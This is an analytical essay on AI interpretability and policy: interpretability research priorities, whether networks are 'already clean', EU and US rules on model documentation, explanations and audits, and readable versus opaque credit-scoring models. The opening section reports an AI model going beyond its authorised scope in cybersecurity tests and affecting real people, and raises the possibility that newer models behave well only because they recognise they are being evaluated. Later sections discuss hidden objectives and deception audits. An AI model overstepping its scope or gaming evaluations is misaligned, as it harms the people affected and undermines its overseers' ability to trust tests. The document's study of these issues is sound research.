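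Evidence from inside the models might help settle a dispute that arose from tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had realised they were being evaluated.

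Behavioural tests cannot easily separate these explanations, because both predict good behaviour in a test. Researchers could repeat the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on the newer models. If misbehaviour returned when they suppressed the models' internal representation of being tested, recognising the test would explain at least part of the improvement. If it did not return, the case for better training would be stronger, though the researchers might have missed the relevant representation.

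### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down completely into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

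Lindsey gives several reasons. Anthropic needs interpretability for its current safety work, to catch misbehaviour during training and use and to predict how training will affect a model. Written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of a model's thinking, and Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it, so monitors that read activations directly are more urgently needed. The incidents also require forensic work, since an investigation often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey includes both of Anthropic's incident assessments in the work the team has invested in.

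Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In March 2025 it reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and it cut back its work on the autoencoders. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) described a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where the team could measure its progress and had an advantage over others.

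Both companies now expect more from partial methods that work on their existing models and require no changes to the architecture. A developer that can catch enough misbehaviour with a probe has even less reason to accept a large interpretability tax.

But the two teams have also moved away from trying to list all of a model's features, the goal that would help an outside auditor most. A monitor detects only the mechanisms it was built to detect. Lindsey's reasons concern urgency and do not imply that complete decomposition is impossible. But if it remains infeasible for ordinary models, models designed to be easier to decompose could offer something that monitoring does not.

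### The claim that networks are already clean

On October 15, 2026, seven weeks before Lindsey's announcement, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay in which he argued that complete understanding might be much closer than most researchers thought. Cammarata had helped establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but he now believes that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence.

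The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata looked at the images again and concluded that it detects V shapes, which appear in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. These further cases matter because almost any list of objects has something in common if a person looks hard enough. A proposed meaning is more convincing if it predicts new cases, including ones where the neuron should not activate.

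Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related meanings as training goes on. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its meanings were unrelated. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes another case, a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The decoded addresses and the translated Bengali also contained "pr" words.

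The essay's main figures concern two language models. The 2023 result, from a project that Cammarata launched at OpenAI, is the usual point of comparison:

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged readable | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |
| What was counted | All 307,200 neurons | A random sample of 500 neurons | Neuron poles |
| Standard | A written explanation predicts the neuron's activations well | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

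A pole is one side of a neuron's range, positive or negative. Another 7 percent or so of the poles in Qwen3-32B, a large open model, had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. Results were roughly similar in mixture-of-experts models and in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

thezvi warns that the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent does not compare like with like, and the table shows why. The models, the units and the standards all differ. Counting poles separately also makes a high score easier, because a neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two readable poles. The 70 percent for GPT-2 XL is the fairer comparison, since it concerns the same model. For a sample of 500, chance accounts for an error of about 4 percentage points either way. The looser standard could account for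 far more.

### What would follow for special architectures

If Cammarata is right, much of the argument for interpretable-by-design models starts from a false premise. Weight-sparse training, sparse neurons and concept modules all try to prevent or work around the mixing of meanings, so they would be expensive solutions to a problem that ordinary models mostly don't have. Cammarata also finds that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, so models would become easier to read as developers scaled them up for commercial reasons.

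Developers could then get the benefits of readability without losing capability. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, or 3.3 million poles. If AI agents could explain each pole for a hypothetical $1, explaining them all would cost $3.3 million, about 0.05% of the $7 billion that an interpretable architecture cost in the earlier example.

Cammarata expects the work to get easier, as with a jigsaw puzzle, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours can mean. He therefore thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than searching an unfamiliar one for a vague concept such as deception. Understanding the whole network would give auditors the completeness they lack, though Cammarata calls this part of the argument highly speculative. If it held up, according to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, it could make possible, among other things, constant monitoring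 of a deployed model's internals for signs of deception. The newsletter also cautions that Cammarata may be wrong about the finding or about what it means.

Even if every neuron has one clear meaning, the connections between neurons are still dense. Each MLP neuron in Qwen3-32B reads from 5,120 channels, so an auditor who knows what a neuron represents still has to find out which inputs matter and how the neuron affects later layers. Weight-sparse training would still have some value because it reduces the number of connections, though not necessarily enough to justify its cost.

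### Nanda's objections

IBTimes UK reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's example neurons still seem to him to have more than one. The dispute is partly about words, since Cammarata accepts that a neuron may have a few meanings but says they belong together from the network's point of view. An auditor has to predict what the neuron will do, so a description such as "pointed shapes" helps only if it covers nearly all the cases that affect the output. Weak activations are a particular concern because people usually infer a neuron's meaning from the texts or images that activate it most.

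The Hindustan Times reports a second objection from Nanda, that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. A list of what each neuron means would not reveal this. A model with 1.6 million neurons has about 1.3 trillion pairs of them, and real computations involve many more than two neurons.

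The unexplained remainder also matters more than its size suggests. If 3 percent of poles are unexplained and scattered at random, a circuit of 100 poles (roughly the scale of Arora and colleagues' verb example) would contain three unexplained poles on average, and would have about a 5 percent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of containing none. This may be tolerable for explaining how a model usually behaves, but an auditor who has to rule something out would want to know what the unexplained poles do.

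Other reactions varied. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. According to a post that thezvi quotes, interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, found it merely fine. thezvi considers the essay an important update on how models work, but does not think it means that interpretability will soon be solved.

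Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary. A technical companion paper is supposed to give the details, including the results for Kimi K3, but it had not come out when IBTimes UK covered the dispute. Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the InceptionV1 neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a Head Topics article that describes the revision, reports that the findings had not yet been peer reviewed. The companion paper would be most useful to auditors if it tested the descriptions on new text, at both weak and strong activations, and reported how much of the model's output the descriptions account for.

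## What laws and voluntary commitments require

Competition gives developers little reason to build an interpretable model, but a law could change that by making an opaque one illegal or expensive to sell. Laws and voluntary commitments may require a company that builds or uses AI to document its model, explain individual decisions, let outsiders audit the model, or build it in a particular way. Only the last of these duties would directly require a model built to be interpretable. The other three could do so indirectly if an opaque model were unable to meet them, but so far an opaque model can meet nearly all of them.

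### Documents about the model

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's architecture, size and training. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026 and can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

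A developer can document a dense model as fully as a sparse one. It can report the number and width of the layers and the sources of the training text without knowing what any of the neurons do.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting developers' duties under the AI Act. Its closest reference to interpretability is in a list of possible safety measures, which includes emerging techniques for making a model's chain of thought transparent. The list also includes filtering training data and monitoring outputs, so a developer can sign the Code and rely on other measures instead.

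American states also mainly require documents. Illinois, California and New York have passed frontier-model laws that are very similar in substance, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report on their models. They must also send state officials their risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. DLA Piper sees these laws as an emerging national standard, although Congress has not passed one.

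The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers' frameworks must cover ten topics, none of which concerns how well anyone understands the model's computation. The topics include how the company decides whether a capability is dangerous, how it protects the model's weights and how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight.

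The Act might even make it slightly more convenient for a developer not to know that its model is deceiving it. If a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls, and this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has happened. A developer that can see deception inside its model will therefore have more to report than one that cannot. The effect is probably small, since developers have their own reasons to want to know about deception.

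### Reasons for individual decisions

Some laws give people a right to know why an automated decision went against them. The most demanding interpretation of such a law comes from a dispute that began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and withheld the rest, citing trade secrecy. The information she received suggested that she was creditworthy.

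In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people subject to automated decisions a right to an explanation. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, even if the calculation is complex. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

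The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result, even though the words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation. A company can find out what different data would have done by changing the inputs to an opaque model and running it again.

The ruling would not necessarily favour a readable model either. A court-appointed expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the value it gave the customer on each factor and a list of scores that the same rule had produced over a year. The Court held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not a sufficient explanation, because it is not concise and intelligible. A complete map of a weight-sparse model's circuits would fail for the same reason. The developer would still have to summarise the map in a few sentences, though the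 map would give it better evidence that the summary was true.

Article 86 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, adds a separate right for decisions that a person or company makes using the output of a "high-risk" system. People can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The academic network AlgoSoc published an analysis arguing that Article 86 may therefore have a limited effect. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, maintains that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. Whoever made the decision could often meet this higher standard with information about inputs and results.

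Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before language models existed. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the principal reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just tell an applicant that her score was too low. The official interpretation by the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. But the lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against the applicant. For example, an appendix to the regulation lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time.

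The CFPB used to address opaque models more directly. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, its guidance stated that a lender could not excuse a violation by claiming its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. On May 12, 2025, the agency withdrew its 2022 circular on complex algorithms and a 2023 circular on refusal notices, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders with opaque models must still give specific and accurate reasons, because the regulation's requirement to do so did not depend on those circulars.

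Another recent change may weaken the incentive that Regulation B gives lenders to look inside their credit models. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the regulation no longer recognises the "effects test" as of July 21, 2026. Under this test, a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group, so lenders had a reason to find out whether their models used a permitted factor as a substitute for a forbidden one.

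### A refused loan

An invented example shows what these rules accept. A lender uses an opaque model to score loan applications and refuses anyone who scores below 620. One applicant has high debt and has lived at her address for a short time. The model gives her 560. The lender then changes these two facts and runs the model again:

| Debt | Time at address | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Short | 560 | Refused |
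| High | Long | 640 | Approved |
| Low | Short | 660 | Approved |
| Low | Long | 700 | Approved |

Lower debt would have raised her score by 100 points and a longer residence by 80, so either change alone would have been enough. Her score is 140 points below the best in the table, and the lender can also divide that gap between the two factors. SHAP, a popular post-hoc method, does this by averaging each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change. Starting from the best score of 700, high debt lowers the score by 60 points if debt changes first and by 100 if it changes second, for an average of 80. A short residence lowers it by 40 points if residence changes first and by 80 if it changes second, for an average of 60.

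These four scores give the lender most of what it needs:

| Rule | An explanation it would probably accept |
|---|---|
| Regulation B | "Level of debt; length of residence" |
| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | The data the model used and how it used them, with the information that lower debt or a longer residence would have led to approval |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | The score's role in the decision, and debt and residence as its main elements |
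| US guidance on bank models | No explanation to the applicant; the bank tests the model and compares its predictions with what borrowers did |

Which European rule applies depends on how the lender uses the score. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in an earlier case on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR would therefore cover decisions by a loan officer who nearly always follows the model. Article 86 of the AI Act matters more if the officer weighs the score against other evidence. In its press release on the 2025 case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court says the GDPR requires the company to explain which personal data it used and how it used them.

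The last row refers to *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued in April. The guidance replaced the framework that banks had used since 2011. The regulators also rescinded 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The new guidance comes closer than the other rules to discouraging opaque models. It treats complex models as riskier and calls for more rigorous testing of those that matter to the bank's business, so a bank might save some work by choosing a simpler model. But the guidance does not require the model to be interpretable. When a bank cannot easily evaluate the theory behind a model, it can use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others. The regulators also accept that vendors may withhold a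 model's code and method, although the bank should still learn about its design, data and performance.

The guidance is not itself enforceable, although regulators can act against unsafe practices. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, so the guidance does not cover frontier language models. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* reports that the regulators plan to request information on such models.

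In the example, the lender never looked inside its model and still doesn't know why the model deducts twice as many points for a short residence when debt is high. Perhaps the model has learned that the combination is common among recent immigrants. Further tests on the lender's data could support or weaken that suspicion, but a faithful account of the model's computation would be more direct evidence.

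The lender's explanation could also be deliberately misleading. Sengupta and colleagues note that someone can manipulate SHAP so that it attributes decisions to harmless factors when the model relies on sensitive ones. SHAP feeds the model artificial applications, so a dishonest lender could build a model that detects them and scores them by a different rule.

All of these duties fall on the lender or the credit agency. They would affect a frontier developer only indirectly, if lenders preferred to buy a model they could explain.

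### Audits and embedded evaluators

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have no such requirement, as Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) suggests that the Illinois law may begin a new phase of AI regulation, in which governments require verification as well as disclosure.

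The auditor checks the company's compliance, not the model's safety. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. A developer that followed its own framework could receive a clean report even if nobody understood its model.

The auditor's access has a similar limit. The Act grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. It does not mention activations, and it mentions model weights only as something to protect. An auditor checking whether a company ran a promised test might ask only for the test records. The developer can also forbid the auditor to copy or remove materials and require the auditor to work on its premises. Interpretability research would still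 be possible under those conditions if the developer provided the computers, but the Act does not require it to.

The Act could make a voluntary commitment to legibility enforceable, because a developer must comply with whatever it writes in its framework. If OpenAI promised in its framework to keep its models' opaque serial depth below a certain number, the auditor would have to check that it had done so, and OpenAI could face a penalty if it broke the promise. OpenAI could later weaken the commitment, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

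The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that provides for a month of government access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft proposed 90 days. The order focuses on cybersecurity, and a voluntary framework sets out how the reviews work. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the White House to publish that framework. While the framework is secret, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether reviewers look inside the models or only test their behaviour.

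Later that month, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). Like the Illinois Act, it concerns how companies supervise their models and lets the companies choose the architecture.

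Third-party evaluators who work inside AI companies might learn more than annual auditors, because they could watch a model develop during training, while an annual auditor might arrive months after its release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, September 2026).

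The value of these pledges depends on how much access the companies give evaluators. Evaluators with white-box access could try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, as Anthropic's researchers did with Sonnet 4.5, but without it they would mostly repeat tests that outsiders can already run. Either way, they would be examining a dense model with post-hoc methods. The pledges could reduce the pressure for interpretable architectures, because a company that admits evaluators can argue that its models already receive independent scrutiny.

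### Proposals to make readability a requirement

The AI Act contains one duty that concerns design. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to design them so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

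A provider could plausibly comply with Article 13 of the EU AI Act by supplying instructions, accuracy figures and a post-hoc explanation of each score, because interpreting an output is less demanding than interpreting the computation behind it. A strict reading, however, could exclude systems that nobody can explain. Sengupta and colleagues observe that companies have mostly responded to the Act's transparency rules by training models to give better outputs, which leaves the models' internal workings as opaque as before.

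They want interpretability to be a design constraint instead. Their proposed architecture would divide a model into modules that people can inspect separately, use sparse connections and limit how many concepts each unit represents. It would also include "audit hooks", which keep tamper-proof records of the model's internal states. In the loan example, an auditor could use these records to trace the refusal to a particular part of the model, then change that part and see whether the model still refused similar applicants. Insurers could charge more for models that they could not inspect in this way.

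Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that these constraints would reduce the model's raw capacity. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a persuasive account of a model fails under close examination. This risk would grow if companies had to produce such accounts to sell their products.

*AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, form a working group on interpretability and control. The group would develop standards for access to models' internal calculations. As an example, the paper describes the National Deep Inference Fabric, a system in which outside researchers send their code to secure computers that hold the model. The researchers can examine and change the model's activations but cannot copy its weights.

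Bau and colleagues argue that such access would help American companies commercially. They report that researchers studying reasoning models had concentrated on DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model with public weights, because OpenAI offered no comparable access to its own. The group had a stake in the outcome, since Bau directs the National Deep Inference Fabric and McGrath co-founded Goodfire. The proposal would provide the white-box access that Illinois auditors are not guaranteed. It would be easier to adopt than a design requirement because a developer could comply without changing its architecture, but it would not make the models more interpretable.

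A more basic objection to a design requirement is that there is no agreed measure of interpretability, so legislators would have to write a proxy into law, and developers would then train their models to satisfy it. If the law required 99 percent of weights to be zero, a developer could comply by pruning a finished model, but this kind of pruning has made image models' circuits larger. A rule that most of each prediction must pass through named concepts would fail if the concepts carried hidden information, as they might in a model like Steerling-8B. Either rule could make models less capable without helping auditors, and could lock the industry into a design that researchers later found inferior.

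A strict rule might also move development elsewhere. In the earlier invented example, an interpretable design left a developer $5.5 billion worse off. If one country required that design and the developer earned $4 billion there, it would lose less by leaving that market than by complying. If all major markets had the same rule, the shortfall could shrink to $0.5 billion, and the developer couldn't avoid the rule by moving to another major market.

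The danger also depends on what triggers the rule. A rule that applies to training gives companies a reason to train abroad, whereas one that applies to sales, like most of the AI Act, covers a model wherever it was trained. A developer could respond to a sales rule by withholding its best model from that market or by selling a separate, readable model there. Auditors in that market could examine the separate model, but they would learn little from it about the models used everywhere else.

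### What would make opacity costly

Legislators could set a standard for the evidence a developer must provide, rather than choose an architecture. For example, auditors might have to show that they would probably have found any serious fault. A dense model could pass if post-hoc methods were good enough. If they were not, the developer would have to improve the methods, build a more readable model or keep the product off the market.

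Such a standard would be demanding. Suppose 10 percent of models have a hidden objective and the law accepts a 1 percent risk that a model has one despite a clean audit. By the formula used earlier to evaluate clean audits, the audit must then detect at least 91 percent of hidden objectives. Anthropic's auditing agents reached only 42 percent, in what was probably an easy case.

Auditors would have to measure the detection rate on copies of the model the developer wants to sell, because success on a small research model might not carry over. An independent group could plant different faults in some copies, train some of those copies to conceal their faults, and leave other copies unchanged to check for false alarms. To show with 95 percent confidence that the detection rate was above 91 percent, the auditors would need to find all the faults in 32 independently altered copies, or test more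 copies if they missed any. These tests would require access to the weights and permission to retrain the model, and the Illinois Act guarantees neither.

Even 32 successes out of 32 would not prove that the auditors could find an accidental fault, which might look nothing like the planted ones. So a regulator could also require developers to describe what they could not explain, such as the share of a model's output that passes through unlabelled concepts or uninterpreted neurons, and to test those descriptions on new inputs. A readable architecture would have a clear advantage under such a rule if its explanations proved more accurate, but sparsity alone would not help.

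The standard would also need a penalty large enough to change the developer's decision. Illinois can impose at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Latham & Watkins. The larger fine is about 0.05 percent of the $5.5 billion shortfall in the invented example. An EU fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a developer with a hypothetical turnover of $50 billion, which is still less than the shortfall. Making release depend on passing the audit would be a stronger incentive than either fine, because a developer that failed would lose the revenue from the model until it passed.

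## What buyers in high-stakes fields have chosen

Even without a new law, buyers could give developers a financial reason to build readable models, by paying more for them or refusing to buy models they can't read. In the inequality for a profit-seeking developer, this would raise R, the added revenue from customers who value readability. Lenders, hospitals, courts and government agencies are the most likely to do this, because they may have to defend their decisions.

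### When a readable model predicts just as well

Many decisions in these fields rely on tabular data, such as a spreadsheet with a row for each person and a column for each fact. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. With meaningful columns such as age and missed payments, simple models often predict as well as complicated ones. Rudin therefore wanted people who make high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones.

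The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a person. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, built an algorithm that searches for the best short list of rules. One of its lists predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if any of these is true:

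- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences.
- The person has more than three earlier offences.

On records from Broward County, Florida, the algorithm's rule lists were right 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 66.0 percent for COMPAS. A short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks get 1 percent of facts wrong, about 73 percent of forms with 130 facts contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and about 3 percent of forms with three facts do.

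COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is a trade secret, so the example is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if its owner published it. A readable method can still make unfair predictions. Both methods wrongly flagged Black people much more often than white people.

The credit example involves a more direct comparison. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main American consumer credit score, challenged researchers to predict who would repay a line of credit secured on their home, and to explain the predictions. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), by Chen, Lin, Rudin and others, describes an entry that needed no separate explanation. It sorts 23 facts about the borrower into 10 groups, such as missed payments and length of credit history. A small model for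 each group estimates the probability of default, and a final step combines the ten estimates:

q = σ(b + a₁q₁ + a₂q₂ + … + a₁₀q₁₀)

Here q₁ to q₁₀ are the groups' estimates, b and the a's are constants learned from past loans, and σ turns the total into a probability. For one applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2 percent, missed payments added 1.97 to the total and length of credit history added 1.95. A loan officer can trace each of these numbers to facts in the application.

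*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) compared this model with many others. Most of them predicted better when the researchers first turned each fact into a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the borrower's accounts were on average less than 48 months old:

| Model | Accuracy with the original facts | Accuracy with yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| FICO challenge entry | – | 73.8% |
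| XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Best neural network (a different one in each column) | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum | 69.9% | 73.1% |

Preparing the data well raised accuracy by about 2 to 3 percentage points, while the choice among the models in the last column changed it by less than 1 point. Accuracy also varied by about 2 points between test sets, so the interpretable model's small lead means little. Rudin helped develop the interpretable models in both examples, but a separate team got a similar result on the FICO data. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that a model made of two rules with three conditions each reached 72 percent accuracy, compared with about 74 percent for the best model of any kind.

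Rudin gives a technical reason why models that are both accurate and readable may often exist. When many different models are about equally accurate on the available data, that large and varied set probably includes a simple one. For example, whether people repay a loan depends partly on events that don't appear in any application, such as losing a job the next year. If these events limit every model to about 74 percent accuracy, a simple model only has to reach 74 percent to match the best.

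### Later comparisons

Other studies have found a modest advantage for opaque models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and an interpretable one had 0.900, so the opaque model ranked about 17 more pairs in every 1,000 correctly.

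Broader benchmarks make the gap look larger. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo, the rating system that chess uses, in which a method rated d points above another should beat it with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that adds up a curve for each variable and for some pairs of variables, scored 1,292. LightGBM, an opaque ensemble of decision trees, scored 1,532. With that 240-point lead, LightGBM should win about 80 percent of comparisons. Opaque models have improved since then. TabFM, a large model pretrained on other tables, led the October 2026 ranking in *Thinking in Depth* (2026). It was 400 points ahead of LightGBM and should beat it 91 percent of the time.

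These results are compatible with Rudin's, because Elo measures how often a method wins, not by how much. A model that is always better by a tenth of a point would have an enormous Elo lead. But small differences can matter to a lender. If a lender loses $300 million a year to defaults, a more accurate model that avoids 2 percent of those losses saves it $6 million a year. The lender would choose a readable model only if readability were worth at least as much as those savings.

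Lenders can also get a limited kind of readability with very little loss in predictive performance. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) tested tree ensembles constrained to match common sense about credit, so that more debt, for instance, could never lower a person's predicted risk. Across five datasets, the constraint reduced AUC by between almost nothing and 2.9 percent, and typically by less than 0.2 percent on the large ones. It guarantees the direction of each effect but leaves the rest of the model as complicated as before.

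How much performance an interpretable model appears to lose also depends partly on which opaque model it is compared with. *XNNTab* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to build an interpretable neural network for tabular data. The network matched or beat an ordinary neural network on six of seven datasets and scored 0.001 lower on the other, so making it interpretable barely reduced its performance. But XGBoost, another opaque model, beat both networks on six of the seven datasets.

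Interpretable models can take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those with the strongest emphasis on keeping models small took significantly longer, which it calls an "interpretability tax". For tabular data, the extra time is usually short. The search for the best rule list on the Broward County records took less than a minute. A lender could easily accept a tenfold increase on a one-minute job, but a frontier developer could not accept one on a training run that takes months.

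An interpretable form doesn't guarantee that anyone can interpret the model. According to Koike (2026, *BAM*), the curves for pairs of variables in some supposedly transparent models are too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Koike replaced them with simple bell-shaped curves and got nearly the same accuracy. The weight-sparse language models had a similar problem, since harder tasks still produced circuits with hundreds of connections.

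### Why language is different

Rudin made the strongest claims only about structured data with meaningful features. Each of the 23 columns in the FICO data has a meaning before any model processes it. A language model receives tokens, whose meaning depends on the tokens around them, and most of its computation turns them into something like meaningful columns.

The additive models that do well in credit fail on text. Suppose a model scores reviews by adding up a number for each word, positive for "good" and negative for "bad". The number for "not" would have to be negative for "not good" to come out negative and positive for "not bad" to come out positive, so no single number works. A separate term for each pair of words would solve this case, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs, and the meaning of a sentence can depend on many words at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability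 with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones, while deep networks generally do better where data are plentiful.

The argument that a simple model is probably among the best is also weaker for language. It works when every good method reaches about the same accuracy, as on the FICO data. Language models have kept improving with more compute, so a simple model that matched last year's best would still be behind. A list of three rules is readable because it does one job, but a model that writes code, translates and answers legal questions would need far more rules than anyone could hold in mind.

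Rudin thought interpretability could extend beyond tables. For images, she describes networks with an extra layer that compares parts of a picture with typical examples from training, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the original ones. Like Steerling-8B's concept module, the extra layer is readable but sits on top of an ordinary network. It also has the same weakness, because a person can see which examples the network matched to the picture but not how it computed the similarity.

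### What lenders, hospitals and courts use

Credit is probably the field where readable models have the best chance, since they sacrifice little accuracy there and lenders must give reasons for refusals. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) write in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* that logistic regression and similar models remain important reference models for regulators and the industry. But the standard choice for a highly accurate score is an opaque tree ensemble, often with a post-hoc explanation. SHAP, the method from the refused-loan example, has become popular with lenders. This account is based on expert judgment, not a count of the models in use.

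Lenders may soon have a reason to choose even more opaque models. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loans, and pretrained models such as TabPFN-3 did best on average, especially with few past loans or few defaults. These models take a table of past loans and new applications as input and predict the outcomes without further training. An auditor would have to work out how the model used the whole table as well as the applicant's own details.

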